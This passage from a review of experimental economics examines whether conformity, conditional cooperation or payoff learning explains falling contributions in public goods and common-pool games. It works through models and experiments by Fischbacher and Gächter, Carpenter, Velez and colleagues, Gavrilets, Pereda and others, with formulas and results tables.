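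The cost depends on how quickly the others follow. If nobody ever adjusts, the player pays an extra token in each of the ten rounds, for a net loss of 6 tokens. If everyone moves toward the group average, the player's own extra contribution shrinks from one token toward a quarter of a token as the others take over the rest. At a p of 0.5, the player's extra contributions add up to about 3.6 tokens, so the player gains by starting high. The player breaks even at a p of exactly 1/3. Above this critical value, selection pushes first contributions up to the whole endowment, and below it, selection pushes them down to zero.

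With these payoffs, games must also last more than four rounds on average for a population that uses (1, 1) to keep out less cooperative strategies. In groups of ten with the same multiplier, the marginal return falls to 0.16 and games must last nearly 14 rounds.

Selection acts on first contributions but not on p. Once everyone contributes the same amount, players with different values of p behave identically, so p drifts at random. In simulations with 100 players, p drifted below 1/3 in cooperative populations, after which contributions collapsed. Later p drifted back up among free riders, and contributions recovered. The population kept oscillating between cooperation and free riding.

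Dong and colleagues conclude that conformity generally promotes the evolution of cooperation, but their model supports a narrower claim, that people have a selfish reason to be generous early on if they expect others to follow. Conformists in the model raise contributions only indirectly, by making it worthwhile for someone else to contribute more. The model also leaves out players who start high and then contribute slightly less than the others, even though such players would profit from being among followers.

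The rule also does not identify a motive. Dong and colleagues use "conformity" and "conditional cooperation" interchangeably and suggest that people follow the average because it keeps their earnings close to the group's. But tit-for-tat is also the textbook example of reciprocity. Players could also move toward the average because they treat others' choices as evidence about what is best, as in Bayesian models of herding.

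### From a taste for conformity to a rule

A taste for conformity can produce something close to the averaging rule. Suppose that a player who expects the others to average c suffers a cost of (k/2)(x − c)² from contributing x, which is the squared cost described earlier with k in place of 2γ. If m is the marginal return, the player's best reply is again to stop slightly short of the others:

x = c − (1 − m)/k.

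With a marginal return of 0.4 and a k of 0.3, the player contributes 2 tokens less than they expect the others to contribute on average. If all players have this preference and expect the others to repeat their last contributions, a group with an average contribution of 10 tokens in the first round averages 8 in the second, then 6, 4, 2 and 0.

Stronger conformity slows the decline without stopping it. When k is 3, contributions fall by 0.2 tokens per round, but the group still cannot settle at any positive amount, because each member would always prefer to give slightly less than the rest. The penalty for differing from the others grows with the square of the difference, so it is almost zero for small differences. Giving one token less than the others carries a quarter of the penalty for giving two tokens less.

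The result changes if discomfort is proportional to the difference, at k·|x − c|. Each token by which the player undercuts the group then saves 1 − m in money and adds k in discomfort. If k is above 1 − m, which is 0.6 here, the player matches the others. Every common contribution from 0 to 20 is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody wants to depart from it alone. If k is below 0.6, the player contributes nothing. A group whose members all have a k above 0.6 stays at whatever level it starts from, but a single member with a k below 0.6 will free ride and pull the others' contributions down.

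| Cost of differing from the others | Best reply when others average c | What happens to a group in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Contributions fall to zero at once |
| Squared difference, k = 0.3 | c − 2 | Contributions fall by 2 per round |
| Squared difference, k = 3 | c − 0.2 | Contributions fall by 0.2 per round |
| Proportional, k below 0.6 | 0 | Contributions fall to zero at once |
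| Proportional, k above 0.6 | c | Contributions stay where they are |

A well-known economic account of such preferences is closer to the proportional version. In *A Theory of Conformity* (1994), the economist Douglas Bernheim assumed that people want others to think well of their character, which others can judge only from their actions. If esteem matters enough, many people with different tastes settle on a single standard, because even a small departure from it damages their reputation. This theory explains why small differences might hurt people's reputations in a village or an office, but players in an anonymous experiment with strangers have little reputation to lose.

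### Why contributions fall

Most conditional cooperators in the 2001 Zurich experiment wrote down amounts slightly below the others' average. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, tested whether this imperfect matching is enough to explain the decline in contributions. Their 140 students filled in the same kind of contribution table and played ten ordinary rounds with the same group size and payoffs. Fischbacher and Gächter reshuffled the groups after every round and asked the students in each round what they expected the others to contribute. Half of the sessions began with the table and half with the ten rounds.

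Expectations followed an averaging rule. A student's belief about the others' average contribution was approximately

0.415 × (what others contributed last round) + 0.569 × (the student's own last belief) + 0.118.

The two weights add up to almost 1, so students' beliefs moved about two fifths of the way toward what they had just seen. Students then contributed an amount between their belief and the amount their table listed for that belief, so they were somewhat more generous in the ten rounds than their tables implied, particularly in the early rounds.

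Dong and colleagues treat the 0.415 in this equation as an estimate of p, which would put the students above the critical value of 1/3. But the equation describes how students revised their beliefs, and average contributions were below average beliefs in almost every round. Because of the reshuffling, a student who started high would also gain little from the people who followed.

To find the cause of the decline, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the sessions while changing one part of the students' behaviour at a time.

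| How simulated players contribute | How they form beliefs | Contributions over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Match their belief exactly | Expect a repeat of the last round | Constant at about 8 tokens |
| Match their belief exactly | Estimated equation | Almost constant |
| Use their own tables | Expect a repeat of the last round | Fall faster than in the experiment |
| Use their own tables and their beliefs | Estimated equation | Fall as in the experiment |
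| All use the average table | Estimated equation | Fall similarly, but level off near the end |

Contributions fell only when players matched others' contributions imperfectly. Beliefs became more pessimistic because contributions fell, and the way students formed beliefs could by itself explain a drop of at most 14%. Differences between people had surprisingly little effect. When every simulated player used the average table, 0.956 + 0.425 × (others' average), contributions declined almost as much as they did with the real mixture of free riders and conditional cooperators. So although a player who free rides whatever others do can bring a group's contributions down, as in the earlier example, they can also fall without one.

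A taste for conformity with a squared penalty does not seem to explain the average table, because it implies the same shortfall at every level. In the table, the shortfall was about 2 tokens when others averaged 5 and more than 10 tokens when others averaged 20. Free riders, who made up 23% of the students, account for part of this, but without them the slope would still be only about 0.55, compared with the slope of 1 that the preference implies. Either many students had some other motive besides conformity and money, or different students had different motives and the average describes few of them.

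The simulations also assume that each person's table stays the same. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, tested this assumption by asking participants for a new plan in every round. At the University of Trento, 134 participants played ten rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner. Each player had 100 tokens and could send 0, 50 or 100 to the other, who received three times that amount. Participants wrote down what they would send if they moved first, and what they would send in response to each of the three possible amounts if they moved second.

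In the first round, 67% of participants planned to send more if their partner did, and 21.6% were selfish, planning to send nothing whatever happened. Many of the conditional cooperators did not stick to their plans. Andreozzi and colleagues called participants stable if their first-round plan was also the one they used most often in the last five rounds. Of the selfish participants, 77.1% were stable, compared with 48.5% of those who matched their partner imperfectly and 29.6% of those who matched exactly. Participants often switched from exact matching to sending nothing, but almost never the reverse.

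Falling expectations explain part of this change. Participants who expected a generous response to a large transfer were more likely to plan conditional cooperation. But even after controlling for beliefs, the odds of choosing such a plan fell by about 16% per round, compared with about 21% without that control. A fixed rule for following others, whether motivated by conformity or reciprocity, cannot explain this result, because participants were changing the rule.

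Andreozzi and colleagues consider three reasons why participants abandoned conditional cooperation. They may have given up after realising that others would not return a favour. They may have learned from experience that sending nothing earns more. Or they may have cooperated strategically at first because they might meet the same partner again. To test the first explanation, the experimenters showed some first movers their partner's whole plan. These participants abandoned conditional cooperation no faster than the rest, which also makes it less likely that people were copying others' plans.

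This evidence conflicts with that of Fischbacher and Gächter, whose students gave similar answers whether they filled in the table before or after the ten rounds. One difference is that students in Zurich completed the table only once, whereas those in Trento could revise their answers after seeing each result. Imperfect matching reproduces the Zurich data well, but it may not be a lasting preference. Some people who look like perfect conformists in the first round may only be trying out a reasonable strategy.

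### Fishing communities in Colombia

Linear public goods games are poorly suited to distinguishing motives by how people respond to others, because a selfish player contributes nothing regardless of what others contribute. Common-pool games, in which players decide how much to take from a shared resource such as a fishery, are better suited. Each unit taken raises everyone's costs, so a selfish player should take less when others take more.

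In *What motivates common pool resource users?*, Velez, Stranlund and Murphy (2009) used this property to compare five motives. The 420 participants came from three regions of Colombia, and 82% lived mainly from fishing. They played ten rounds in fixed groups of five and could extract between 0 and 8 units each. The group would earn most if everyone took 1 unit, while selfish players would end up taking 6 units each. Before learning the result of a round, participants also stated how much they expected the other four to take in total.

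For each motive, Velez and colleagues worked out the best reply to those expectations. A conformist in their model maximises

earnings − (k/2)(own extraction − others' expected average)².

With the payoffs in the experiment, this gives a best reply of

x = (99 − 2.75X + kX/4)/(5.5 + k),

where X is the total that the player expects the other four to take. With no conformity, this is 18 − 0.5X, up to the maximum of 8. If k is above 11, the response changes direction and the player takes more when others take more.

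| Motive | Predicted response to higher expected extraction by others |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | Take less, once below the maximum |
| Self-interest and altruism | Take less, and usually less than a selfish player would |
| Self-interest and reciprocity | Take less at first, then match the others' average |
| Self-interest and dislike of inequality | Much the same as with reciprocity |
| Reciprocity without self-interest | Match the others' average exactly |
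| Self-interest and strong conformity | Take more, but by less than full matching |

In this model, a reciprocator's response dips because the player cares about money as well as rewarding restraint. A reciprocator puts a positive value on others' earnings as long as they take less than the reciprocator does. But the resource is very profitable when others leave it alone, so the reciprocator takes more than they do, though less than a selfish player would, and cuts back as the resource becomes less profitable.

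In all three regions, participants on average took steadily more as they expected the others to take more. For each additional unit they expected the other four to take in total, they took 0.10 units more on the Caribbean coast and 0.12 more on both the Pacific coast and the Magdalena River. Matching the others' average exactly would have meant taking 0.25 more. Velez and colleagues also let the slope vary across four ranges of expectations and found that it was not negative in any of them. They concluded that self-interest combined with a strong preference for conformity best described average behaviour. Measured against the others' average instead of their total, the slopes are 0.40 to 0.48, close to the 0.425 in the average Zurich table.

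They also concluded that conformity had made people more cooperative, because average extraction was 4.6 units instead of 6. The model gives little support to this conclusion. When all players take the same amount and expect this, the penalty for differing is zero, which leaves the same condition as for selfish players. A group of identical conformists can therefore still settle only at 6 units, however strongly they conform.

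The gap seems to come from the participants' expectations. On average, they thought that the other four would take 15.4 units, but the actual total was 18.3. A slope of 0.12 corresponds to a k of about 26, and a player with this preference who expects 15.4 units takes about 5. Conformity can thus lead players who are optimistic about others to take less. As they learn that the others take more than they expected, though, the same preference should lead them to take more. Extraction rose slightly over the ten rounds, but only the increase on the Magdalena River was statistically significant, so something else may have limited extraction.

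Velez and colleagues mention that what looks like conformity may be a norm that participants brought from their fishing communities. They also stress that their result describes average behaviour and does not show that every participant was a conformist. A mixture of selfish players and players who match others exactly could also produce a moderate upward slope. Since participants earned nothing for accurate predictions, some may have assumed that others would do what they were about to do themselves.

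### Personal norms and the pull of payoffs

If people have their own view of the right contribution, they may hold out against both money and the group. In 2021, Gavrilets, in *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*, proposed a model that combines these influences. A person's utility from action x is

π − ½A₁(x − y)² − ½A₂(x − ỹ)² − ½A₃(x − x̃)² − ½A₄(x − G)².

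Here π is the expected material payoff, y is what the person thinks is right (their own norm), ỹ is what the person believes others think is right, x̃ is what the person expects others to do, and G is the action that an authority recommends. The weights A₁ to A₄ measure how much the person minds departing from y, ỹ, x̃ and G respectively, so A₃ is the taste for conformity.

A simpler version for the public goods game shows what conformity adds. Suppose that players care only about money, their own norm and the others' average contribution, with weights h for the norm and k for conformity. The best reply is

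x = [h·y + k·c − (1 − m)]/(h + k),

so the response to the others' average has a slope of k/(h + k), which is less than 1. This could help to explain the moderate slopes in Zurich and Colombia. If all players have the same weights and correct expectations, and nobody is at the minimum or maximum, the group's mean contribution is

(mean personal norm) − (1 − m)/h.

The strength of conformity, k, does not appear in this formula. For example, four players might each have a different view of the right contribution (16, 12, 8 and 4 tokens), with a marginal return of 0.4 and an h of 0.3. Without conformity, they each contribute 2 tokens less than their norm, or 14, 10, 6 and 2. They contribute 10.6, 8.9, 7.1 and 5.4 with a k of 0.3, and 9.6, 8.5, 7.5 and 6.4 with a k of 0.6. The mean is 8 in all three cases. Conformity makes the contributions more alike, but their average depends on what people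 think is right and how much they care about it.

In the full model, each person's norm also changes after every round, moving part of the way toward what the person did and what the group did. Since contributions are below norms, this lowers the norms, which lowers the next contributions. If the norms in the example moved a tenth of the way toward the group's average each round, the mean contribution would fall by 0.2 tokens per round. Gavrilets therefore predicts that material payoffs and the values promoted by an authority largely determine a group's long-run average. If there is no authority and everyone's norms are flexible, the group ends up contributing what selfish players would.

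*Disentangling material, social, and cognitive determinants of human behavior and beliefs* (Tverskoi, Guido and colleagues, 2023) fits this model to a common-pool experiment in Spain, and *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of the experiment in China. Together, the experiments had 509 participants, who played one round a day for 35 days in groups of six that changed daily. Each participant divided 30 points between extracting from the common pool and a safe alternative. The group earned most if everyone put 14 points into extraction, but selfish players would settle at 24. In every round, participants also reported their personal norm and their beliefs about others.

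The fitted equation was

x = B₀θ + B₁y + B₂ỹ + B₃x̃,

where θ is the extraction that would earn most given what the person expects others to do. Each coefficient B is the relative weight of one influence. For every participant, the researchers compared 32 versions of this equation that left out different terms, and averaged the estimates according to how well each version fitted. In both countries, personal norms and the expected behaviour of others had the largest weights. Material payoffs and beliefs about what others approved of had the smallest, although all four weights were above zero.

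Payoffs nevertheless seem to have had a large effect on how much the groups ended up extracting. In the supplement to *Co-evolution of behavior and beliefs in social dilemmas*, Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues estimated that, without any advice from the experimenters, extraction was converging to 21.6 points in Spain and 23.9 in China, almost exactly the selfish level. Average personal norms levelled off at 17.4 in Spain and 20.4 in China. Even with a small weight, payoffs can determine the level of extraction if they always push in the same direction, while conformity mostly pulls people toward one another. Extraction stayed lower in Spain partly because of "stubborn" participants, who never changed their norms. These participants extracted less than others in Spain, but not in China, where they gave their norms little weight.

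Gavrilets and colleagues grouped participants by the estimated weights they gave to different considerations. Those who relied mainly on their personal norms extracted the least in both countries. In Spain, a separate cluster gave very high weight to what they expected others to do, and extracted the most by the end. The researchers attribute the higher extraction in China to stronger conformity rather than greater interest in money, since payoffs had a smaller weight there than in Spain.

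In other versions of both experiments, participants saw a daily reminder that the group would earn most if everyone extracted 14 points. Some participants kept their extraction fairly low at first, then raised it abruptly after seeing others ignore the reminder. The researchers call them "conditional compliers". The fitted equation describes these people badly because, like the averaging rule, it assumes that responses are gradual. They seem to have reacted only once others passed some threshold.

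The weight on others' expected behaviour is not a pure measure of conformity. The model has no term for reciprocity, so anyone who extracted more to retaliate against the group would also appear to be a conformist. Gavrilets and colleagues say their design excludes reciprocity, but although changing the groups every day prevented participants from repaying particular individuals, they could still react to how people in general had treated them. Participants also stated their norms and expectations just before choosing, which may have encouraged them to act consistently with what they had said.

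Gavrilets and colleagues applied the same equation to two Spanish experiments with a collective-risk game. Six players with 100 points each had to contribute a total of 300 points to avoid a 60% or 90% risk of losing everything they had left. Cooperation can be in a player's own interest in this game, because a selfish player should contribute 50 points if the others each do. Personal norms again had the largest weight, and it was larger than in the common-pool games. Average earnings fell throughout the common-pool experiments, but in the collective-risk games they fell steadily only after the risk dropped from 90% to 60%.

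## What happens when players see every contribution

A player who follows the averaging rule needs to know only the total or mean of what the others contributed. Copying the most common contribution takes more information. A player who sees only that the other four members of a group contributed 40 tokens in total cannot tell whether they gave 10, 10, 10 and 10; 5, 5, 10 and 20; or 0, 0, 20 and 20. Copying the most common contribution would mean giving 10 in the first case, 5 in the second, and either 0 or 20 in the third.

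Experimenters can look for conformist copying by showing some players a list of individual contributions and others only the total. If the list makes no difference, players are probably not copying the most common contribution. If it does make a difference, conformist copying is only one possible explanation. The list also reveals that whoever contributed least earned most, and it lets players copy the most or least generous member. Generous players can also use it to show the others what they are doing, which is hard to do through a total.

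### A model of conformity to free riding

Carpenter began with a model in which each member of a large population contributes either everything or nothing. Players join new random groups in every round, and a behaviour spreads if it earns more than average. Because free riders and contributors meet the same mixture of groupmates over time, free riders out-earn contributors only by the net cost of contributing, e(1 − m), where e is the endowment and m is the marginal return. With an endowment of 20 tokens and a marginal return of 0.75, this is 5 tokens. If a share p of the population free rides, that share grows at the rate 5p(1 − p).

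To this, Carpenter added a cubic conformity term, 60p² − 20p − 40p³. It factors into 20p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is Boyd and Richerson's conformist rule multiplied by 20. If conformity has a weight of α, free riding grows at the rate

(1 − α)·5p(1 − p) + α·20p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The table compares growth without conformity to growth when α is 0.5. The units of time are arbitrary, so only the comparison matters.

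| Share of free riders | Growth without conformity | Growth with conformity |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | −0.56 |
| 37.5% | 1.17 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 62.5% | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.36 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.95 |

With conformity, free riding dies out if less than 37.5% of the population free rides at the start. Above that point it spreads, but more slowly than it would without conformity until 62.5% of the population free rides. If half the population free rides at the start, the share of free riders stays lower than it would be without conformity until it reaches about 79%, and is higher from then on.

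This is Henrich and Boyd's equation with a scaled disadvantage of 5/20, or 0.25, so contribution can be stable if α is above 0.2. Carpenter chose the factor of 20, and a smaller factor would raise this threshold. Carpenter was less interested in the stable outcome than in the last two rows of the table, where conformity speeds up free riding. If free riding is common enough at the start and people conform, it should grow faster when players can see how common it is.

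### Carpenter's experiment

The 165 participants played ten rounds in groups of five, with the same endowment and marginal return as in the model. Carpenter reshuffled the groups after every round to give players no reason to reward or punish particular groupmates. After each round, 80 participants saw their own contribution, their group's total and their own earnings. The other 85 also saw what each groupmate had contributed, without names.

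Average contributions began at about half the endowment in both conditions. They then fell faster among participants who saw the list, as Carpenter had predicted. Over the whole experiment, these participants kept significantly more (p = 0.03). However, the test treats each session's average in each round as independent, although the ten averages from one session depend on one another. With only five sessions of each kind, the difference is less certain than the p-value suggests.

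The list also affected how much contributions varied. In the first round, the variance was about 27 in both conditions. By the last round, it had doubled to 56.5 among participants who saw only the total, but was 29.5 among those who saw the list. Much of this gap opened after the ninth round, when the variances were 53.4 and 42.1. Until then, contributions had also been growing more varied among participants who saw the list, but more slowly. The variance was significantly lower with the list in only half of the rounds, and only at the lenient 10% significance level.

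Carpenter then used three things to estimate how many tokens a participant kept: how many they had kept in the previous round, the share of free riders in their previous group, and how much more free riders had earned than the average player. Because contributions vary in amount, Carpenter had to decide what counted as free riding, and tried three definitions.

| | Gave a quarter or less | Gave a third or less | Gave half or less |
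|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the share of free riders in the previous group | 4.27 | 4.75 | 4.39 |
| Additional effect with the list | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Effect of free riders' extra earnings | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Effect of tokens kept in the previous round | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

In a group of five, each additional free rider raises the share of free riders by 20 percentage points. This means that participants kept almost one extra token for each additional free rider they had met. Seeing the list of individual contributions made this response 5 to 11% stronger, depending on how a free rider was defined.

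Most of the response cannot be the kind of conformity Carpenter wanted to test, because it was nearly as strong among participants who could not see how many people free rode. These participants knew the group's total, which is lower when more people free ride, and a player who follows the average would react to the total. Only the small additional effect depends on seeing individual contributions.

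Carpenter argued that reciprocity could not explain the decline, because it makes no sense to punish strangers for what earlier groupmates did. But Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations showed that contributions can fall in reshuffled groups simply because people give somewhat less than they expect from others. Reshuffling therefore does not rule out conditional cooperation as the cause.

### Why the most common choice stayed at half

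Among participants with the list, the most common contribution was half in both the first and last rounds. Carpenter took this as a sign that contributing half had become a norm that others moved toward. But if participants were copying the most common contribution, the average should have stayed near 10 tokens, and it fell faster than in the condition without the list. Conformity to this norm could explain why contributions stayed similar, but something else must have lowered them.

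The model cannot represent a norm of contributing half, because its players give everything or nothing. In the regression, whether contributing half counts as free riding depends on the definition used. Under the loosest definition it does, so participants who converged on half would appear to be conforming to free riding. Showing the list of individual contributions had its largest additional effect under this definition.

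The behaviour of the most generous participants may reconcile the two results. Without the list, contributions in the last round had two peaks, at 5 tokens and at the full 20. With the list, the main peak was at 10. If seeing others' contributions led full contributors to drop to 10 but did not lead free riders to give more, both the average and the variance would fall. This would be one-sided conformity, in which people use the group as a reason to give less but not to give more.

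The list may also have shown players that free riders earn more. If the members of a group contribute 20, 10, 10, 10 and 0 tokens, each receives 37.5 tokens from the project. The full contributor ends with 37.5, those who gave half with 47.5, and the free rider with 57.5. Participants who saw only the total of 50 could work out their own earnings but could not tell that someone else had earned much more.

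Carpenter tested for this by checking whether participants with the list reacted more to free riders' extra earnings, and found no significant difference. But the estimates were very imprecise. Under the strictest definition, the additional effect was 0.37 with a standard error of 1.55, so the true effect could have been many times the 0.13 estimated for the other participants. Carpenter also measured free riders' extra earnings across the whole session, but participants could see only their own group. Anything they learned from a successful groupmate could therefore have been measured as a response to the number of free riders.

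### Seeing contributions and seeing earnings

Later experiments have separated information about contributions from information about earnings. The largest recent one, reported in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. Whether players could see others' earnings was among the features that best predicted how punishment would affect a group's welfare, though it mattered less than whether players could communicate.

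Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, came closer to Carpenter's question. In Lausanne, 616 participants played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with a marginal return of 0.4. After each round, players in some groups saw only their groupmates' contributions, others only their own earnings, others both and others neither, but nobody saw a groupmate's earnings.

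Among players who saw only their own earnings, contributions fell by 3.6 percentage points per round, from 49% of the endowment to 18%. Among those who saw only contributions, they fell by 1.9 points per round, from 47% to 29%. Contributions fell 1.5 points per round faster when players saw both contributions and their earnings than when they saw contributions alone, even though they could have calculated their earnings themselves. Showing both made no clear difference compared with showing earnings alone. Players who saw only contributions did not reduce their own significantly faster than players who saw nothing.

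Players who were shown contributions saw a full list in the first year of the study and only the group's average in the second. Burton-Chellew and Guérin expected that a list might either slow the decline, because players could signal that they were willing to cooperate, or speed it up, because they might react more strongly to low contributors than to high ones. The effects of the different kinds of information did not differ significantly between the two years. Nicholas Bardsley and Rupert Sausgruber likewise found that only the average mattered. The two parts of the Lausanne study are not a perfect comparison of lists and averages, because they took place a year apart and had slightly different rules about who could take part. They do suggest that a list alone does not teach most players that free riding pays. Players seem to learn more readily from earnings shown on the screen than from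 earnings they would have to calculate.

*Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) compares 71 studies of public goods games in fixed groups, with 5,565 participants in total. Contributions were about 5 or 6 percentage points higher when players saw what each member had contributed, controlling for the marginal return and other feedback. They were about 12 points lower when players saw what each member had earned, and this drop was 17 or 18 points in games with a marginal return below 0.7.

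These comparisons are between experiments that may also have differed in other ways. The effect of showing individual contributions was also modest and sensitive to the analysis, and it was not significant on its own. The effect of showing earnings is easier to interpret, because it was absent in the first round, when players knew what feedback they would receive but had not yet seen any. Fiala and Suetens suggest that players may imitate the highest earner, think more about money or become discouraged by unequal outcomes, but their data cannot separate these explanations.

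Seeing the same list of contributions may also lead generous players to give more and ungenerous players to give less. Bigoni and Suetens, in *Feedback and dynamics in public good experiments*, found that players contributed less when they saw one another's earnings than when they saw one another's contributions. Players who were already inclined to contribute tended to imitate the highest contributor, so they were not necessarily following the majority.

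### When the format changes but the facts do not

In several experiments, the presentation of information mattered as well as its content. In *The signaling role of feedback in the repeated public goods game*, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024) had 96 students in Wuhan play 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Half saw their own contribution, the group's total and their own earnings. The others also saw how much they had kept, the total contributed by the other three members, and the results of all earlier rounds. Students shown less could have worked out or written down these extra details.

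Students with the detailed display contributed 20.5% of their endowment on average, compared with 14.7% for the rest, a marginally significant difference (p ≈ 0.06). Liu and colleagues believe that the display encouraged players, especially free riders, to contribute as a signal of their willingness to cooperate. Students who had behaved as conditional cooperators in an earlier task did not respond significantly to it. Conformity would not explain an effect of the display, because both groups had the same information to conform to. But average contributions already differed in the first round, at 27.7% and 21.3%, before anyone had seen any results, so the display may not have caused all of the later difference.

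Players' responses to the contributions they see also depend on whether they know how those contributions were selected. Irlenbusch, Rilke and Walkowitz (2018), in *Designing feedback in voluntary contribution games*, showed players either the highest or the lowest contribution in their group. When players did not know how the example had been chosen, seeing the highest raised contributions and seeing the lowest reduced them. When they knew, it made no difference which one they saw. If players were only imitating the example, knowing the selection rule should not have mattered. They seem instead to have treated the example as evidence of what the group was like, and to have discounted it once they knew it was unusual.

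Information about people outside the group may also affect contributions. In *Stimulating Contributions to Public Goods through Information Feedback*, Janssen, Lee and Sundaram (2016) had participants contribute time to an online public good over five days. Telling them how other groups were doing had a small positive effect, after allowing for differences between the groups. The previous day's contributions by others in their own group also had a significant effect.

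### Lists in groups that stay together

If players follow their groupmates, seeing a list of individual contributions should have different effects in fixed and reshuffled groups. In *Feedback in Voluntary Contribution Mechanisms*, Croson (2001) put 48 students into fixed groups of four. Each student had an endowment of 25 tokens and a marginal return of 0.5. Half of the groups saw the other members' contributions listed in increasing order without names, and the rest saw only the total. All groups played ten rounds and then, unexpectedly, ten more.

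Croson wanted to test the claim by economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972) that team members shirk less if others can observe each person's effort. Contributions averaged 10.9 tokens in groups that saw the list of individual contributions and 9.0 in groups that did not. This difference was not significant over the whole game, but the groups with the list did contribute significantly more in the second ten rounds. Two earlier experiments that Croson discusses, one by Jane Sell and Rick Wilson and the other by Joachim Weimann, also found no difference in average contributions over the whole game.

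People played very differently in the two conditions, which the averages don't show. In the first ten rounds, participants who saw the list contributed nothing 31% of the time, compared with 6% for those who saw only the total. They also contributed everything somewhat more often, 28% of the time compared with 21%. In the second ten rounds, participants with the list contributed nothing 38% of the time and everything 30% of the time, compared with 8% and 10% for those who saw only the total. The variation was mainly between groups. Some groups with the list contributed everything until the last few rounds, while others contributed very little.

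Croson concluded that each group had developed its own norm. This could explain why seeing a list of contributions increased variation in Croson's experiment and reduced it in Carpenter's. Players who keep meeting new people come to share one norm across the session, whereas fixed groups can move in different directions. However, if players copy the contributions they see, the list should also make members of the same group more alike, and Croson reports no such reduction in variation. Each condition had only six groups, so a few unusually cooperative or uncooperative ones could account for much of the result.

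Seeing a list of every contribution had no consistent effect on how much players gave in these experiments. Contributions fell faster with the list in Carpenter's experiment, fell at about the same speed with or without it in Lausanne, and were somewhat higher with it in the studies that Fiala and Suetens collected.

### Histograms in large groups

A list of every contribution becomes impractical in a group of hundreds, but an experimenter can still report how many people gave each amount. Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019), in *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, compared the effect of showing players this information, which they call a histogram, with that of showing the group's average. Their Spanish volunteers played one round a day online for 14 days. Each player had 10 points per round and could contribute 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

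Pereda and colleagues recruited five groups of about 100 people and one of about 1,000. The marginal return was 0.1 in the smaller groups and 0.01 in the largest, so if everyone contributed fully, earnings would multiply tenfold in every group. One smaller group and the group of 1,000 saw only the average. Two groups saw the histogram and the average, and two saw only the histogram. Those four groups received the histogram as a written description rather than a graph.

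First-round contributions averaged 46.6% of the endowment, and average contributions later differed only moderately between the groups. They rose slightly for three to eight rounds and then declined. The groups of 100 and 1,000 that saw only the average behaved almost identically. The distribution of contributions changed most with the feedback.

| Feedback | Group size | Where contributions gathered | Players who tracked neither the mean nor the two most common choices | Players not predicted by the group's past mean or most common choice |
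|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | Around the mean | 64% | 69% |
| Mean | 1,000 | Around the mean | 58% | 93% |
| Both, first group | 100 | Mostly 6 to 8 points | 52% | 72% |
| Both, second group | 100 | Between the patterns for the mean and the histogram | 56% | 70% |
| Histogram, first group | 100 | 0 and 10 points | 46% | 70% |
| Histogram, second group | 100 | 0 and 10 points | 50% | 71% |

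In the groups that saw only the histogram, players had split between contributing everything and contributing nothing by the sixth round. Pereda and colleagues suggest that this could be herding, but neither averaging nor strict conformist copying would produce this kind of herding. Averaging would bring the extremes together. Under strict conformist copying, players should converge on one contribution because they all see the same most common choice, unless two choices are almost exactly tied.

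Other kinds of copying could produce two peaks. People may move toward a cluster near their own contribution, which fits the definition of conformity to popular values proposed by Denton, Feldman and Johannemann. Or, as Bigoni and Suetens observed, generous players may follow the most generous, while others join the free riders they see. A written description may also draw attention to how many people gave everything or nothing, and players may find these extremes easier to react to than the amounts in between.

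Players could have calculated the average from the histogram, yet many behaved differently when they also saw the average. People seem to use an average as a reference point when it is shown to them explicitly. The evidence is limited because members of a group of 100 influence one another, so each group counts as only one observation, and the two groups that saw both kinds of information behaved differently from each other.

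Individual players' behaviour over the 14 days was less orderly. Between 46% and 64% of players made contributions that did not correlate significantly with the group's mean, its most common contribution or its second most common. Pereda and colleagues then used a Granger causality test to check whether past values of the group's mean or most common contribution helped predict a player's contributions. For 69% to 93% of players, neither did.

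These figures may overstate how many players ignored the group. With only 14 observations per person, a test can easily miss a real but moderate influence. It would also miss someone who looked at the first few histograms and then gave everything in every later round, because a constant series cannot correlate with anything. But few players were that steady, since only about 17% made the same choice in at least 80% of rounds. The tests can also err in the other direction, because two series that both decline will be correlated even if neither affects the other. The group can therefore show a clear pattern even if most of its members don't visibly follow it.

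### A Bayesian model of herding

In *Herd Behaviour in Public Goods Games*, Pereda (2024) proposed a model of the groups that saw histograms. Its players form a belief about how likely people are to contribute each amount, update it when they see the group's choices, and choose their own contributions at random according to the updated belief, without trying to earn money.

The initial belief is a Dirichlet prior, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of proportions. One can think of it as a group of imaginary players whom each real player has seen before the game. For each contribution x, the prior has a weight α_x, which is the number of imaginary players who gave x. The weights add up to α_0. In the first round, a player contributes x with probability α_x/α_0. Afterwards, if c_x of the n players contributed x in the last round, the probability of contributing x is

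(c_x + α_x)/(n + α_0).

In one version, Pereda took the prior weights from the 2019 experiment: 0.1, 0.2, 0.32, 0.2, 0.07 and 0.11 for contributions of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points. They add up to 1, so the prior counts as much as one extra player. If 40 of 100 players contribute 4 points, each player contributes 4 in the next round with probability (40 + 0.32)/(100 + 1), or 0.399.

That is almost exactly the 40% who chose 4 points in the last round. The model's players therefore use unbiased copying, with a very slight pull back toward their starting belief, although Pereda describes the model in terms of conformity and convergence.

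Pereda ran four versions, 100 times each, with 100 and with 1,000 players. In two of the versions, 5% of players always gave everything and 6% always gave nothing.

| Version | Starting belief | Fixed players | Result with 100 players | Result with 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All amounts equally likely | None | Large differences between runs | 98% of runs alike |
| B | From the experiment | None | About half of runs centred on half the endowment; another 36% similar but more spread out | 97% of runs close to the starting distribution |
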